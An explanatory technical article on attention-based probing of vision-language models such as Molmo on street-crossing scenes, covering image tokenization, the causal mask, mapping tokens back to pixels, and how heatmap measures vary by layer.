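# Attention-based probing of vision-language models on street scenes: finding the layers behind an answer

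## How a vision-language model reads a street scene and a question

A vision-language model is a program that takes an image and text as input and produces text. Suppose the image shows a crosswalk where the pedestrian signal displays a raised hand, meaning "Don't Walk", and the text is the question "Is it safe to cross the street?". The right answer is "no", and the signal is a good reason for it, but the model could give that answer without using the signal. It might instead be responding to a vehicle elsewhere in the picture, or it might have learned in training to answer cautiously about any street.

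Attention-based probing is a method for telling these cases apart. A vision-language model processes its input in a series of steps called layers. Each layer contains multiple attention heads, which work in parallel and carry information from one part of the input to another. For any head, a researcher can compute how strongly a word such as "safe" draws on each part of the photograph and overlay the result as a heatmap. The researcher then changes something inside the model, runs it again and compares the answers. The aim is to find the layers and heads that the answer depends on.

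The crosswalk scene and the question come from a City College of New York project funded by the US Department of Transportation and described in *Exploring Top-Down Visual Attention for Transportation Behavior Analysis* (Abdulrahman, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Computer vision researcher Zhigang Zhu and transportation researcher Alison Conway led the project. With a budget of $245,046, the team originally planned to develop models that anticipate where drivers and pedestrians look and how they react, and to improve navigation for automated vehicles (Center for Understanding Future Travel Behavior and Demand, 2024). It later narrowed the work to pedestrians in places such as signalized intersections. In its final report, dated May 2026, the team argues that agencies need to know where a model focuses before they can rely on it at a crosswalk, and presents a probing tool for that purpose and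 a modified vision-language model. A follow-on phase extends the work to the walkability of sidewalks and streets. The National Center for Understanding Future Travel Behavior and Demand lists $180,000 for this phase through August 2026.

### From patches to an answer

Most open vision-language models share a layout that *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) describes as a vision encoder, a projector (also called a connector) and a language model. The City College team worked with Molmo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI that follows this layout. The sizes below are for Molmo-7B-D and come from *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024).

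The vision encoder takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, giving a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. For a large photograph, Molmo runs the encoder on several crops as well as on the whole frame. The encoder turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and refines these vectors over 23 layers of its own. The connector then merges each two-by-two block of patches into one vector, leaving 144, and converts each vector to the 3,584 numbers that the language model uses. Each resulting vector is an image token, which represents a small area of the picture. One or a few tokens would cover the signal.

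The model splits the question into text tokens, here "Is", "it", "safe", "to", "cross", "the", "street" and "?", and looks up a vector of 3,584 numbers for each. It then joins the image and text tokens into one sequence. Molmo puts the image first, row by row from the top left, and then the text. This order is common. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens (2025)* gives the typical training order as system prompt (a fixed text of general instructions), image, question.

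The sequence now passes through the layers of the language model. Molmo-7B-D has 28 layers with 28 heads each, 784 in total. (The City College report doesn't specify which size of Molmo it used, but it also gives 28 layers, and Molmo-7B-D is the only size listed by Deitke and colleagues with that number.) In every layer, the heads first move information between tokens, and then a small network transforms each token's vector separately. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and picks a likely one, such as "No". It appends that token to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Any information from the photograph that affects the answer must therefore reach the final position, either directly from the image tokens or through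 other tokens.

### The attention formula

A head multiplies the hidden state of each token by three learned matrices and so obtains three vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. With the queries of all tokens stacked in a matrix Q, the keys in K and the values in V, and with d for the length of a key, the head computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the dimension d of the vectors. The softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and multiplying by V averages the values using those weights.

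In this example with invented numbers, a head has d = 4 and there are three tokens: an image token covering the signal, another covering the road surface, and the text token "safe". The query of "safe" is (1, 1, 1, 1). The keys are (2, 1, 1, 0) for the signal, (1, −1, 0, 0) for the road surface and (1, 1, 0, 0) for "safe". The dot products of the query with the keys are 4, 0 and 2, and dividing them by √4 gives scores of 2, 0 and 1. The softmax raises e to each score, which gives 7.39, 1 and 2.72, and divides by their sum of 11.11 to give weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the values, cut to two numbers each for brevity, are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (2, 2), the head's output for "safe" is (7.1, 1.4), most of which comes from the signal.

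The weights 0.67 and 0.09, drawn over the two areas of the picture, form this head's attention map for "safe". The map doesn't show the value vectors. A token whose value vector is close to zero adds almost nothing to the head's output, even if its weight is large.

### The causal mask

Language models write from left to right, and their designers train them so that no token can draw on what comes later. Pei, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference*, write this rule, the causal mask, as a matrix M inside the formula:

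softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M) V, where M is 0 if the token being read is the reading token itself or an earlier one, and −∞ if it is a later one.

Since e to the power of −∞ is 0, later tokens get no weight. In the example, suppose the road-surface token's query is (0, −2, 2, 0). Its scores are 0 for the signal, 1 for itself and −1 for "safe". The mask replaces the −1 with −∞, and the other two scores give weights of 0.27 for the signal and 0.73 for the road surface. The signal token comes first, so it can attend only to itself.

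| Reading token | Weight on signal | Weight on road surface | Weight on "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| signal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| road surface | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 |
| "safe" | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

Replacing "safe" with another word changes only the bottom row. The same holds in a full model. The image tokens enter the first layer as vectors from an encoder that does not receive the question. In that layer, each one attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, which are other image tokens or the system prompt, so its new hidden state contains nothing from the question. This reasoning applies to every later layer, so the hidden states of the image tokens are the same whether the user asks about safety or the color of a bus. The question can act only at text positions, where its tokens draw different information from these fixed image vectors. A change in the heatmap between two questions therefore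 reflects a change in how the model reads the image vectors, not in the vectors themselves.

In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) measured how the question's position affects the image tokens in the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. They compared the image tokens in a full prompt with those from a run on the image alone, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The mean similarity was 0.91 when the question came after the image, and they attribute the difference from 1 to the system prompt, which comes before the image. The mean fell to 0.86 when the question came first, and to 0.62 for the tokens that changed most.

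Putting the question before the image usually gives worse results than putting it after, even though the image is then encoded with the question in view. On NaturalBench, which gives credit for a group of related questions only if every answer is right, Abhinandan and colleagues measured 0.270 with the question first and 0.351 with it last. When hundreds of image tokens separate the question from the answer, the answer attends little to the question. *Replay Before You Reply* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead gave the model the image and the question twice, so that the second copy of the image could attend to the question. The average over 12 benchmarks rose for all 12 models in the main comparison, by 0.1 to 1.7 points. The mask therefore seems to lower accuracy slightly, but it doesn't account for all of the gain, because in several models even a blank second image helped, apparently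 by giving the model more room to compute.

The argument holds only if the image comes before the question, the encoder does not receive the question, and the mask stops image tokens from attending to the question. Some models do not meet the last condition. *PaliGemma (2024)* describes a model with no mask on the input, so image tokens can "lookahead" at the task, and the robot model in *Pelican-VLA 0.5 (2026)* also lets image and instruction attend to each other. A more common change is to lift the mask only among the image tokens, on the grounds that a picture has no natural first and last part. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs (2025)* proposes this, and Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report notable gains from it in *Molmo2*, the successor to Molmo. The argument still holds with this change, because the image tokens still cannot attend to the question.

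The City College team deliberately broke the second condition by modifying Molmo so that its encoder receives the question through a feedback path. Its image tokens can therefore differ from one question to the next. The conclusions drawn from the mask apply to the ordinary Molmo but not to this version.

### Three mechanisms under one name

Writers use "visual attention" for at least three different computations. Inside the vision encoder, patches attend to other patches. In a standard model no text takes part in this, and a heatmap made from it is the same for every question. (Molmo's connector also uses a little attention of its own when it merges four patches into one.)

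In Molmo, LLaVA and the Qwen-VL family, text tokens attend to image tokens within the shared sequence, as in the example above. The City College heatmaps show this attention. Because image and text tokens share a sequence, each head divides its attention weight between them, and it may put nearly all of that weight on other words.

Llama 3.2 Vision, a model from Meta, processes the image through dedicated cross-attention layers at certain depths instead of placing it in the text sequence. In these layers, the text supplies the queries and the encoder's output supplies the keys and values, so the attention weights sum to 1 over the image alone. A weight of 0.05 on the signal therefore means something different in Llama 3.2 Vision than in Molmo, and a finding about one model's layers must be tested again before it is applied to the other.

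The title of the City College project uses the term "top-down attention", which in psychology means looking guided by a person's goal. The feedback path is meant to produce something similar inside the encoder, but the heatmaps come from the language model, so a well-placed heatmap is at best indirect evidence that the feedback works.

### Attending, encoding and depending

Three claims about a layer are easy to confuse. The first is that the layer attends to a region, meaning that at least one of its heads puts much of its attention weight on, for example, the signal. The second is that the layer encodes a fact, meaning that its hidden states differ in a regular way between scenes with a "Don't Walk" hand and scenes without one. The third, which matters most for safety, is that the answer depends on the layer, meaning that the answer would change if the layer worked differently. An attention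 map supports only the first claim.

Theodoridis and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which models often attended to the correct region and still answered wrongly. They also made simulated traffic images that differed in only one detail, such as the presence of a pedestrian, and trained simple classifiers to detect that detail in the hidden states. In some cases the classifier succeeded but the model still gave the wrong answer. They call this a cognitive failure, and they call it a perceptual failure when the classifier cannot detect the detail either.

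Abhinandan and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL with the question placed after the image. The position from which the model answers attended to the image, with a peak of 0.094 of its attention weight. Blocking this connection in all 36 layers did not change accuracy on 250 yes/no items, while blocking the connection to the question lowered it by 0.056. The model could still use the image because the question tokens had already taken in information from it, and the block left that route open. Accuracy was also only 0.588 to begin with, so it had little room to fall. Still, a heatmap taken at the answering position would have highlighted a connection that the answers could do without.

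To test dependence, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by blocking attention or by copying hidden states from one run into another. This requires open weights, because a commercial service typically returns only the text of the answer and perhaps some token probabilities, and doesn't let users read or change attention weights or hidden states. Zhang and colleagues could try repeating the image and the question on GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, because repetition only changes the input. For their attention maps, they had to use Qwen2.5-VL, whose weights anyone can download.

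## Tracing each image token back to pixels

The model outputs a head's attention to the image as a list of numbers, one for each image token. The list contains no coordinates, so to draw it as a heatmap, a researcher has to work out which part of the photograph each token covers. The software has already resized the photograph, padded it with black to fit a fixed shape and cut it into overlapping crops, and the connector has merged the patches in groups of four and laid the results end to end. A heatmap that ignores any of these steps can look plausible but put the attention in the wrong place, such as on a shop window when the head attended to the pedestrian signal.

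Abdulrahman and colleagues call their solution to this problem the core technical achievement of the City College project. They outline it, and the exact numbers are in the Molmo image-processing code that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

### How Molmo cuts up a photograph

Molmo's encoder accepts only squares of 336 by 336 pixels. The software first makes a global crop by shrinking the whole photograph to fit inside one square and filling the rest with black. It then cuts up to 12 high-resolution crops from a larger version of the same photograph. The City College team shows an example with all 13 crops.

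To arrange the high-resolution crops, the code compares every grid of at most 12 squares. It picks the one that needs the least enlargement or, if the photograph is too big for all of them, the least shrinking. It then resizes the photograph to fit the grid without changing its proportions, centers it on a black canvas and cuts up the canvas. A photograph of 1600 by 900 pixels is placed on a canvas of 1008 by 784, which is cut into three rows of four crops.

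Neighboring crops overlap. The encoder processes each crop separately, so without an overlap it would see the patches along a cut with half their surroundings missing. Deitke and colleagues illustrate this with a bicycle whose brand name falls across a cut. With overlapping crops, at least one contains the whole name, and they found that overlap improved results significantly. After encoding, the software discards a margin of four patches, or 56 pixels, on every side where a crop meets a neighbor. The remaining parts fit together exactly, with no gaps and nothing covered twice. (The appendix by Deitke and colleagues gives the overlap itself as 56 pixels. In the code that is the margin on each side, and two neighboring crops share 112 pixels.)

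The connector merges patches two by two, so each crop corresponds to a grid of 12 by 12 cells. An index table records where each cell's token sits in the sequence, with −100 marking any cell that has no token. In the code, only the discarded overlap gets −100, and the black padding keeps its tokens. The City College team's picture of the table shows −100 along the borders of the high-resolution crops, but the team attributes it to padding as well as overlap. Molmo adds a learned vector to any patch that is partly or wholly padding, so that it can distinguish padding from a photograph with naturally black borders, and passes the result to the language model. The version of Molmo in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, does the same and drops only the cells with negative indices.

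For the 1600 by 900 photograph, 720 of the 1,728 high-resolution cells have no token. That leaves 1,008 high-resolution tokens, and the global crop adds 144, for a total of 1,152. Of these, 264 cover only black. A head can attend to these tokens like any others, but their weight is lost when the researcher trims the heatmap to the photograph.

The tokens of the global crop come first in the sequence, row by row. The high-resolution tokens follow in rows of 36 that run across the whole canvas, so each row crosses all four crops before the next begins. The software also inserts a marker after every row and at the start and end of both parts. Counting rows, columns and positions from 0, the token in row 5, column 7 of the global crop is at position 73 of the image sequence, after one start marker, five rows of 13 positions and seven more tokens. Someone who forgets the row markers and divides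 the sequence into rows of 12 will place this token in row 6, column 0, at the left edge of the photograph instead of to the right of the center.

Forgetting the padding causes a subtler error. The tokens in row 3 of the global crop cover the part of the photograph between 52 and 186 pixels from the top. If a researcher stretches the 12 by 12 grid over the photograph, attention to those tokens appears between 225 and 300 pixels from the top, and the model seems to have attended to something below a signal high on its pole instead of the signal itself.

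### From a token to a box in the photograph

The City College function build_token_regions_exact computes a box for every token, and invert_resize_and_pad carries the attention weights back to the original photograph. For Molmo, the whole mapping goes as follows:

1. Look up the token in the index table to find its crop and its row r and column c in that crop's grid.
2. Multiply by 28, the width of two patches. Within the crop, the cell runs from 28c to 28(c + 1) horizontally and from 28r to 28(r + 1) vertically.
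3. Add the crop's offset on the canvas, which is 224 pixels for every crop to its left and for every crop above it. The global crop has no offset.
4. Subtract the padding on the left and at the top.
5. Divide by the scale at which the software resized the photograph, and trim the box at the photograph's edges.
6. Give each pixel in the box the token's attention weight. Where a pixel lies in more than one box, take the average.
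7. Normalize the map, for example by dividing by its largest value, and color it.

With k for the number of crops to the left, p for the padding on the left and s for the scale, steps 2 to 5 put the left edge of the box at

x = (28c + 224k − p)/s

The same formula with rows in place of columns gives the top edge. The offset must be applied before the division because it is measured in pixels of the resized photograph, not the original.

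In the example's global crop, the scale is 336/1600, or 0.21, so the photograph shrinks to 336 by 189 pixels. The code works in whole pixels, so it splits the remaining 147 rows into 73 above the photograph and 74 below. The table follows one token from the global crop and one from a high-resolution crop.

| | Global crop | High-resolution crop in row 1, column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid cell | row 5, column 7 | row 4, column 6 |
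| Scale | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Padding above | 73 | 108 |
| Within the crop | x 196–224, y 140–168 | x 168–196, y 112–140 |
| With the offset added | x 196–224, y 140–168 | x 616–644, y 336–364 |
| With the padding subtracted | x 196–224, y 67–95 | x 616–644, y 228–256 |
| In the photograph | x 933–1067, y 319–452 | x 978–1022, y 362–406 |

(With padding of exactly 73.5, the global token would cover y 317–450. The difference of two pixels hardly matters for a token this large.)

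Each token from the global crop covers a square 133 pixels on a side in the original image. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 120 tall fits inside that square and shrinks to about 8 by 25 pixels in the global crop. A map made from the global crop therefore can't show whether a head attended to the pedestrian or to the crosswalk beside them.

The high-resolution token covers a square 44 pixels wide in the middle of the same area, so the pedestrian now spans at least three tokens from head to foot. If the researcher had divided by the scale before adding the offset, the box would have been 263 pixels too far to the left, far enough to attribute the attention to someone else. A higher-resolution camera doesn't make the tokens finer relative to the scene, so distant pedestrians stay small in the model's input. A photograph of 3840 by 2160 pixels gets the same three rows of four crops, and each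 high-resolution token then covers a square 107 pixels wide, which is the same fraction of the picture.

Abdulrahman and colleagues write that their mapping ensures "zero loss of spatial fidelity". This fairly describes the coordinates, but the map can't be finer than the tokens, and smoothing the colors between them only makes it look finer. As evidence that the boxes are right, the team overlays the token grid on a street scene, where it lines up with a pedestrian in mid-stride, the crosswalk markings and the traffic signal. This visual check would catch a gross error like the missing row markers but might miss a shift of a dozen pixels. A stricter test would use an artificial image in which each pixel's color encodes its coordinates. After the software resizes and cuts this image, the researcher can use each patch's average color to work out where it came from and compare that with the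 computed box.

### Where a token sits and what it contains

Even a perfect box shows only which pixels the token's patches came from. By the time the token reaches the language model, it may also contain information from well outside the box.

The mixing begins in the vision encoder, which has no causal mask, so every patch can attend to every other patch of the same crop in every layer. The connector takes its input from two of the encoder's later layers, after the patches could exchange information in more than a dozen layers. The designers made the crops overlap so that patches near a cut can take in some information from beyond it, including from strips whose own tokens the software then discards.

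In the example, a high-resolution crop covers 533 by 533 pixels of the photograph. The token in the table has a box 44 pixels wide, but its content can come from anywhere in its crop, which spans x 711 to 1244 and y 184 to 717. The content of a token in the global crop can come from anywhere in the photograph. A token on bare asphalt may therefore carry information about a car several meters away, and experiments that swap activations have found that background tokens contain information about objects.

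The language model mixes the tokens further. The causal mask lets each image token attend to the ones before it, and the global crop comes first, so every high-resolution token can take in information about the whole scene from the first layer onward. In later layers, a token's hidden state can therefore depend less and less on the pixels in its box.

A bright spot on the signal means that the attention head attended to the token there, but it doesn't establish that the head extracted "raised hand" from that token. Similarly, a head that attends to empty road may be picking up information about a vehicle. In the City College team's modified Molmo, a token's contents can also change from one question to the next, even though its box stays in the same place.

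### What averaging and normalizing hide

Because the high-resolution tokens fit together without overlap, each pixel of the photograph lies in one box from the global crop and one from a high-resolution crop, and the averaging in step 6 mostly combines these two layers. In the example, one global token covers the same area as about nine high-resolution tokens. Suppose a head gives the global token a weight of 0.009 and each of the nine others 0.001. The area then receives the same total attention through each layer, 0.009, but a plain average of the weights at each pixel is 0.005, and nine-tenths of that comes from the global token. The average therefore understates attention to fine detail. Dividing each weight by the area of its box before combining the layers would correct this.

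Drawing the two layers separately would be even more informative, because the averaged map looks similar whether the head attends to the global crop or a high-resolution one. The difference matters a great deal for a small pedestrian signal, where the hand symbol may be a blur of two or three pixels in the global crop but has a visible shape in a high-resolution crop.

Normalizing each attention map by its own largest value hides how much of a head's attention goes to the image rather than to words. Suppose one head gives half of its attention to the image, with a peak of 0.05 on the signal, and another gives the image only 0.005 in total, with a peak of 0.0005 in the same spot and the same pattern around it. Their normalized maps are identical, although the first head gives the image a hundred times as much attention. The second head could be irrelevant to anything the model does with the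 photograph. Printing the image's total share of attention next to each map would distinguish the two heads.

### What Molmo2 changed

Molmo2 keeps Molmo's 14-pixel patches and, for still images, its two-by-two merging, so a full cell is still 28 pixels wide within its crop. According to the appendix by Clark and colleagues, Molmo2 uses a different vision encoder, SigLIP 2, and crops of 378 by 378 pixels. The software no longer pads the picture with black but stretches or squeezes it to fit, even if this changes its proportions. The inverse mapping therefore has no padding to subtract, but it needs separate horizontal and vertical scales. For the global crop of a 1600 by 900 photograph, these are about 0.236 and 0.42, and the token in row 5, column 7 covers x 830–948 and y 333–400. In Molmo, the same cell started more than 100 pixels further to the right.

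The crop now has 27 patches on each side, which doesn't divide evenly into pairs, so the last row and column of tokens cover fewer patches than the others. A program that assumes every token covers the same area will stretch the map slightly. Clark and colleagues report that Molmo2 can also use more crops, up to 8 in training and 24 when answering. A large street photograph may therefore keep more of its detail.

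For video, Molmo2 saves computation by taking two frames per second, using a single crop for each frame and merging the patches three by three. Each token of a 1600 by 900 frame then covers 178 by 100 pixels, the same area as a global token in the original Molmo, and there are no high-resolution crops to add detail.

Molmo2 lifts the causal mask among image tokens, even between different images or frames. A token at the top left of the global crop can therefore draw on all the other image tokens, including the high-resolution ones, from the first layer of the language model. Each token still corresponds to the same box of pixels, but the connection between its position and its content is even weaker, so heatmaps from Molmo2 need more caution.

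For tasks that need a precise location, Ai2 has since developed MolmoPoint, which points at an object by selecting an image token and then one of the patches that the connector merged into it, according to the model's code on Hugging Face. On PointBench, a test of pointing, Ai2 reports an average accuracy of 70.7% for the 8B version, compared with 68.7% for Molmo2 at the same size.

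## Reading attention maps layer by layer

Molmo-7B-D has 784 heads, so a single word of the question yields 784 attention maps, too many to judge by eye. Researchers reduce each map to a few numbers and compare these across layers. Each number measures a different property of the map, and treating them as interchangeable has led to some apparent contradictions in the literature.

### Amount, place and spread

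For one head and one text token, let aᵢ be the attention weight on image token i. The total attention to the image is the sum of these weights, T = Σaᵢ. The region share R is the fraction of T that falls on the tokens covering a chosen area, such as the pedestrian signal. To measure concentration, a researcher divides each weight by T to get pᵢ = aᵢ/T and computes the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy H is 0 if one image token receives all the weight and ln N if N tokens receive equal weights. Raising e to the power H gives an effective number of tokens. The table applies these measures to three invented heads and a four-token image.

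| | Signal | Car | Road | Sky | Words | T | R (signal) | H | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| Head B | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| Head C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 4.0 |

Heads A and B give the image the same total attention with the same entropy, but A attends to the traffic signal and B to the sky. Head C gives the image twice as much attention as either but doesn't focus on any particular region. A large region also receives a large share of attention by chance, so a fair score compares its share with that of randomly placed regions of the same size. All of these numbers also depend on the token position from which attention is read, and changing it can change which heads rank highest.

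In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the AUROC to measure where attention falls. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen token inside the marked region receives more attention than one outside it. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the weights, so a layer that gives the image 1% of its attention can score as well as one that gives it half.

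### What averaging over heads hides

Many studies average the heads of a layer before measuring anything. Take a layer of 28 heads in which one head gives the signal a weight of 0.50 and the sky nothing. The other 27 each give 0.001 to the signal and 0.04 to a patch of sky. The averages are

- signal: (0.50 + 27 × 0.001)/28 = 0.019
- sky: (27 × 0.04)/28 = 0.039

The sky is now twice as bright as the signal, although one head put half of its attention on the signal. If the heads in the other 27 layers also match the majority, averaging all 784 heads gives 0.0016 for the signal and 0.040 for the sky, so the signal would be invisible on a heatmap.

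Taking the largest weight across heads instead of the mean would preserve the focused head, but also every stray peak. It is safer to score heads separately and average only those that a researcher has chosen using other images.

### Attention rollout

A map from one layer also doesn't show how tokens mixed in earlier layers, where the word "safe" may already have picked up information about the signal. Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed attention rollout in 2020 to trace such indirect routes.

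Rollout starts from the head-averaged attention matrix A of each layer, with one row per reading token. A layer adds the output of its heads to the vector that a token already has, so the token keeps its earlier content. Rollout represents this by adding the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rows then sum to 2, and halving them restores a sum of 1:

Â = (A + I)/2

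Multiplying the matrices from the last layer back to the first, Â_L ⋯ Â₂Â₁, estimates what share of each final token comes from each input token.

For a two-layer example, let the first layer have the attention weights from the causal-mask example, where "safe" gave 0.67 to the signal, 0.09 to the road surface and 0.24 to itself. In the second layer, let "safe" give 0.10 to the signal, 0.70 to the road and 0.20 to itself. After adding the identity and halving, the rows needed are these:

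| Layer and reading token | Signal | Road | "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, signal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, road | 0.135 | 0.865 | 0 |
| Layer 1, "safe" | 0.335 | 0.045 | 0.62 |
| Layer 2, "safe" | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The signal's share in the final "safe" is the sum of the contributions from three routes. The direct route contributes 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, the route through the road token 0.35 × 0.135 = 0.047, and the route through "safe" itself 0.60 × 0.335 = 0.201, for a total of 0.30. The same calculation gives 0.33 for the road and 0.37 for "safe". A heatmap of the second layer alone would show seven times as much attention on the road as on the signal, but rollout gives them nearly equal shares.

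Rollout leaves out much of what a layer does. It ignores the value vectors, so it would still assign the signal 0.30 if the signal's value vector in layer 1 were close to zero. It averages the heads, so it can't represent a second-layer head that reads only the output of one first-layer head. Because every weight is positive, it also can't show one contribution canceling another.

Attention maps leave out the feed-forward blocks, the small networks that follow the attention heads in each layer. Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, tracked the margin between the scores of the correct answer and the best wrong answer from layer to layer. They attribute 82.1% of the margin's growth at the peak to feed-forward blocks in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 68.2% in Qwen2-VL-7B and 47.6% in PaliGemma-3B.

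In a deep model with a causal mask, rollout can also give too much weight to the first token. That token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. If all later tokens give it 10% of their attention in each of 28 layers, the share that remains elsewhere is 0.95²⁸, or 0.24. Rollout then assigns 76% of the final token's share to the first token, which may be only a start marker.

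### Attention sinks and the neutral prompt

Attention sinks are tokens that draw heavy attention from many heads but carry no content relevant to the task. A common explanation is that the softmax forces each head's weights to sum to 1, so a head whose pattern matches nothing in the prompt must still put its weight somewhere. Weight on a token with a small value vector adds little to the head's output. The sink is often the first token in text, and may be a patch of sky or wall in an image. *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (Xi, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on visual attention sinks as one indication that models give too little attention to informative parts of an image.

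One correction uses a second prompt. The researcher runs the model on the same photograph with the question and with a neutral instruction such as "Describe the image", reads the same head from the same position and divides the first map by the second. Here is an invented example:

| Image token | Weight with the question | Weight with the neutral prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0.012 | 0.003 | 4 |
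| Car | 0.009 | 0.006 | 1.5 |
| Road | 0.004 | 0.004 | 1 |
| Sky | 0.040 | 0.040 | 1 |

The correction moves the map's peak from the sky to the signal. In the ordinary Molmo, the image tokens are identical in both runs, so the ratio isolates the effect of the wording. The ratio would not isolate that effect in the City College team's modified version.

Dividing the question's attention map by the neutral prompt's map can exaggerate tiny weights. A token whose weight rises from 0.00001 to 0.00005 gets a ratio of 5 and appears brighter than the signal, so it makes sense to add a small constant to both maps or leave out tokens with negligible weight. Division can also remove attention that is relevant to the safety question, because a model given a neutral prompt to describe the street may well attend to pedestrians and traffic lights too. A ratio of 1 means only that the question did not change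 the attention to a token, which may still matter to the answer.

Liu and colleagues clean their maps without a second prompt. They noticed isolated bright patches far from the relevant evidence and attributed them to similar textures or edges. Their filter replaces a patch's score with the average of its eight neighbors' scores if it is more than ten times each of theirs. Leaving this step out lowered the accuracy of their full method from 73.4% to 70.9%. On a street scene, however, the filter could erase the attention on a distant pedestrian signal that fits within one token.

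### Which layers attend to the evidence

*Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (Bi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of how attention to the image varies by layer. The researchers asked nine LLaVA-type models 5,700 counting questions with single-digit answers and recorded how much attention each head gave to the image when the model produced the digit. Total attention to the image was high in the first layers, fell, rose again in intermediate layers and declined toward the end. The heads that attended most to the image clustered in certain layers, and models from the same family largely shared them.

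Drawing a box around the relevant objects barely changed this pattern, but naming the objects in the question activated additional heads. On other benchmarks, the totals instead showed distinctive activity mainly in the first few layers, so Bi and colleagues added concentration as a second measure.

A year later, Liu and colleagues described a different progression in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They found that early layers concentrated on the text and later layers gave relatively more attention to the image. In their example pictures, the first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the image. Layers 6 to 11 gave the image little attention and showed no clear pattern, and roughly layers 16 to 26 focused on the evidence.

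The two accounts of the early layers seem to conflict because Bi and colleagues added up the attention to the whole image, while Liu and colleagues calculated it per token. The counting prompts had about 650 tokens, of which 576 came from the image. A head that attended equally to every token would therefore give the image 89% of its attention. If a head gives it 60%, the image still gets more than the text in total, but the average text token gets about five times as much as the average image token. The imbalance in token counts is greater in Molmo, where the 1600 by 900 photograph alone produces 1,152 image tokens. A high total in an early layer may simply reflect the number of image tokens.

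To find the layers that locate evidence best, Liu and colleagues used 100 examples from TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. The relevant areas of each photograph were marked by hand. They averaged the attention heads in each layer and selected the top tenth of layers by AUROC.

| Model | Layers | Best layers | AUROC, best layers | AUROC, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 14, 15, 17, 19 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
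| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40 | 13–16 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 18, 22, 24 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 49–53, 55, 56 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 17, 19, 21, 23 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 35, 37, 40, 41, 47, 53, 58 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

These results only partly support the summary that deep layers locate the evidence. In the larger LLaVA model, the best layers are in the first half of the network, while in the larger Qwen model they begin about three-quarters of the way through. Even in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the best layers start earlier than the example pictures suggest. Molmo therefore needs its own layer-by-layer profile, preferably made with street scenes, because finding a line of print is a different task from judging whether a car will stop.

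Mann and colleagues found that in LLaVA-1.5 the entropy of image attention dropped sharply at layer 2, stayed almost flat for 28 layers and rose at the end. In Qwen2-VL, attention sharpened again at layers 17 and 25, whereas in PaliGemma entropy declined steadily. Despite the early drop in LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues saw no clear pattern in layers 6 to 11. Sinks could explain both observations, because a few background tokens that take most of the image attention produce low entropy without highlighting any evidence.

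### Flood depth in street images

In *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery*, Fuad and Qian (2026) examined these questions on street imagery by asking Llama 3.2 11B Vision to estimate the depth of the water around a vehicle in centimeters. The model's eight cross-attention layers are numbered 3, 8, 13, 18, 23, 28, 33 and 38. Attention in these layers covers only the image, so T is always 1 and only place and concentration can vary.

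The researchers first tested seven prompts on the unmodified model with 4,971 computer-generated images, for 34,797 trials. A detailed prompt that prescribed the output format and supplied data about the vehicle gave an average error of 14.1 cm. Step-by-step reasoning gave 38.4 cm, a simple prompt gave 45.2 cm, and a vague prompt produced no valid answers. The attention maps, averaged over heads, still looked much the same for all prompts and highlighted the vehicle body, wheel arches and waterline. The correlation between attention patterns and error was 0.032, which is statistically significant with so many trials but accounts for only 0.1% of the variation in error.

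Fuad and Qian conclude that the prompts mainly affected how the model turned visual information into an answer. The errors are large enough to support this. The simulated depths range from 0 to 40 cm, so a fixed guess of 20 cm would never be off by more than 20 cm. Average errors near 40 cm suggest that the model failed to produce a sensible number, a failure that attention maps would be unlikely to predict. Because the maps hardly varied, the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if the model attended to the wrong part of the scene.

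Their comparison of concentration across prompts is less reliable. The average entropy is negative for four of the seven prompts, down to −345 for the vague one. Attention weights can't have negative entropy, so the calculation must have used other values or had a numerical error. Their claim that the detailed prompt produces the most stable attention is based on these figures.

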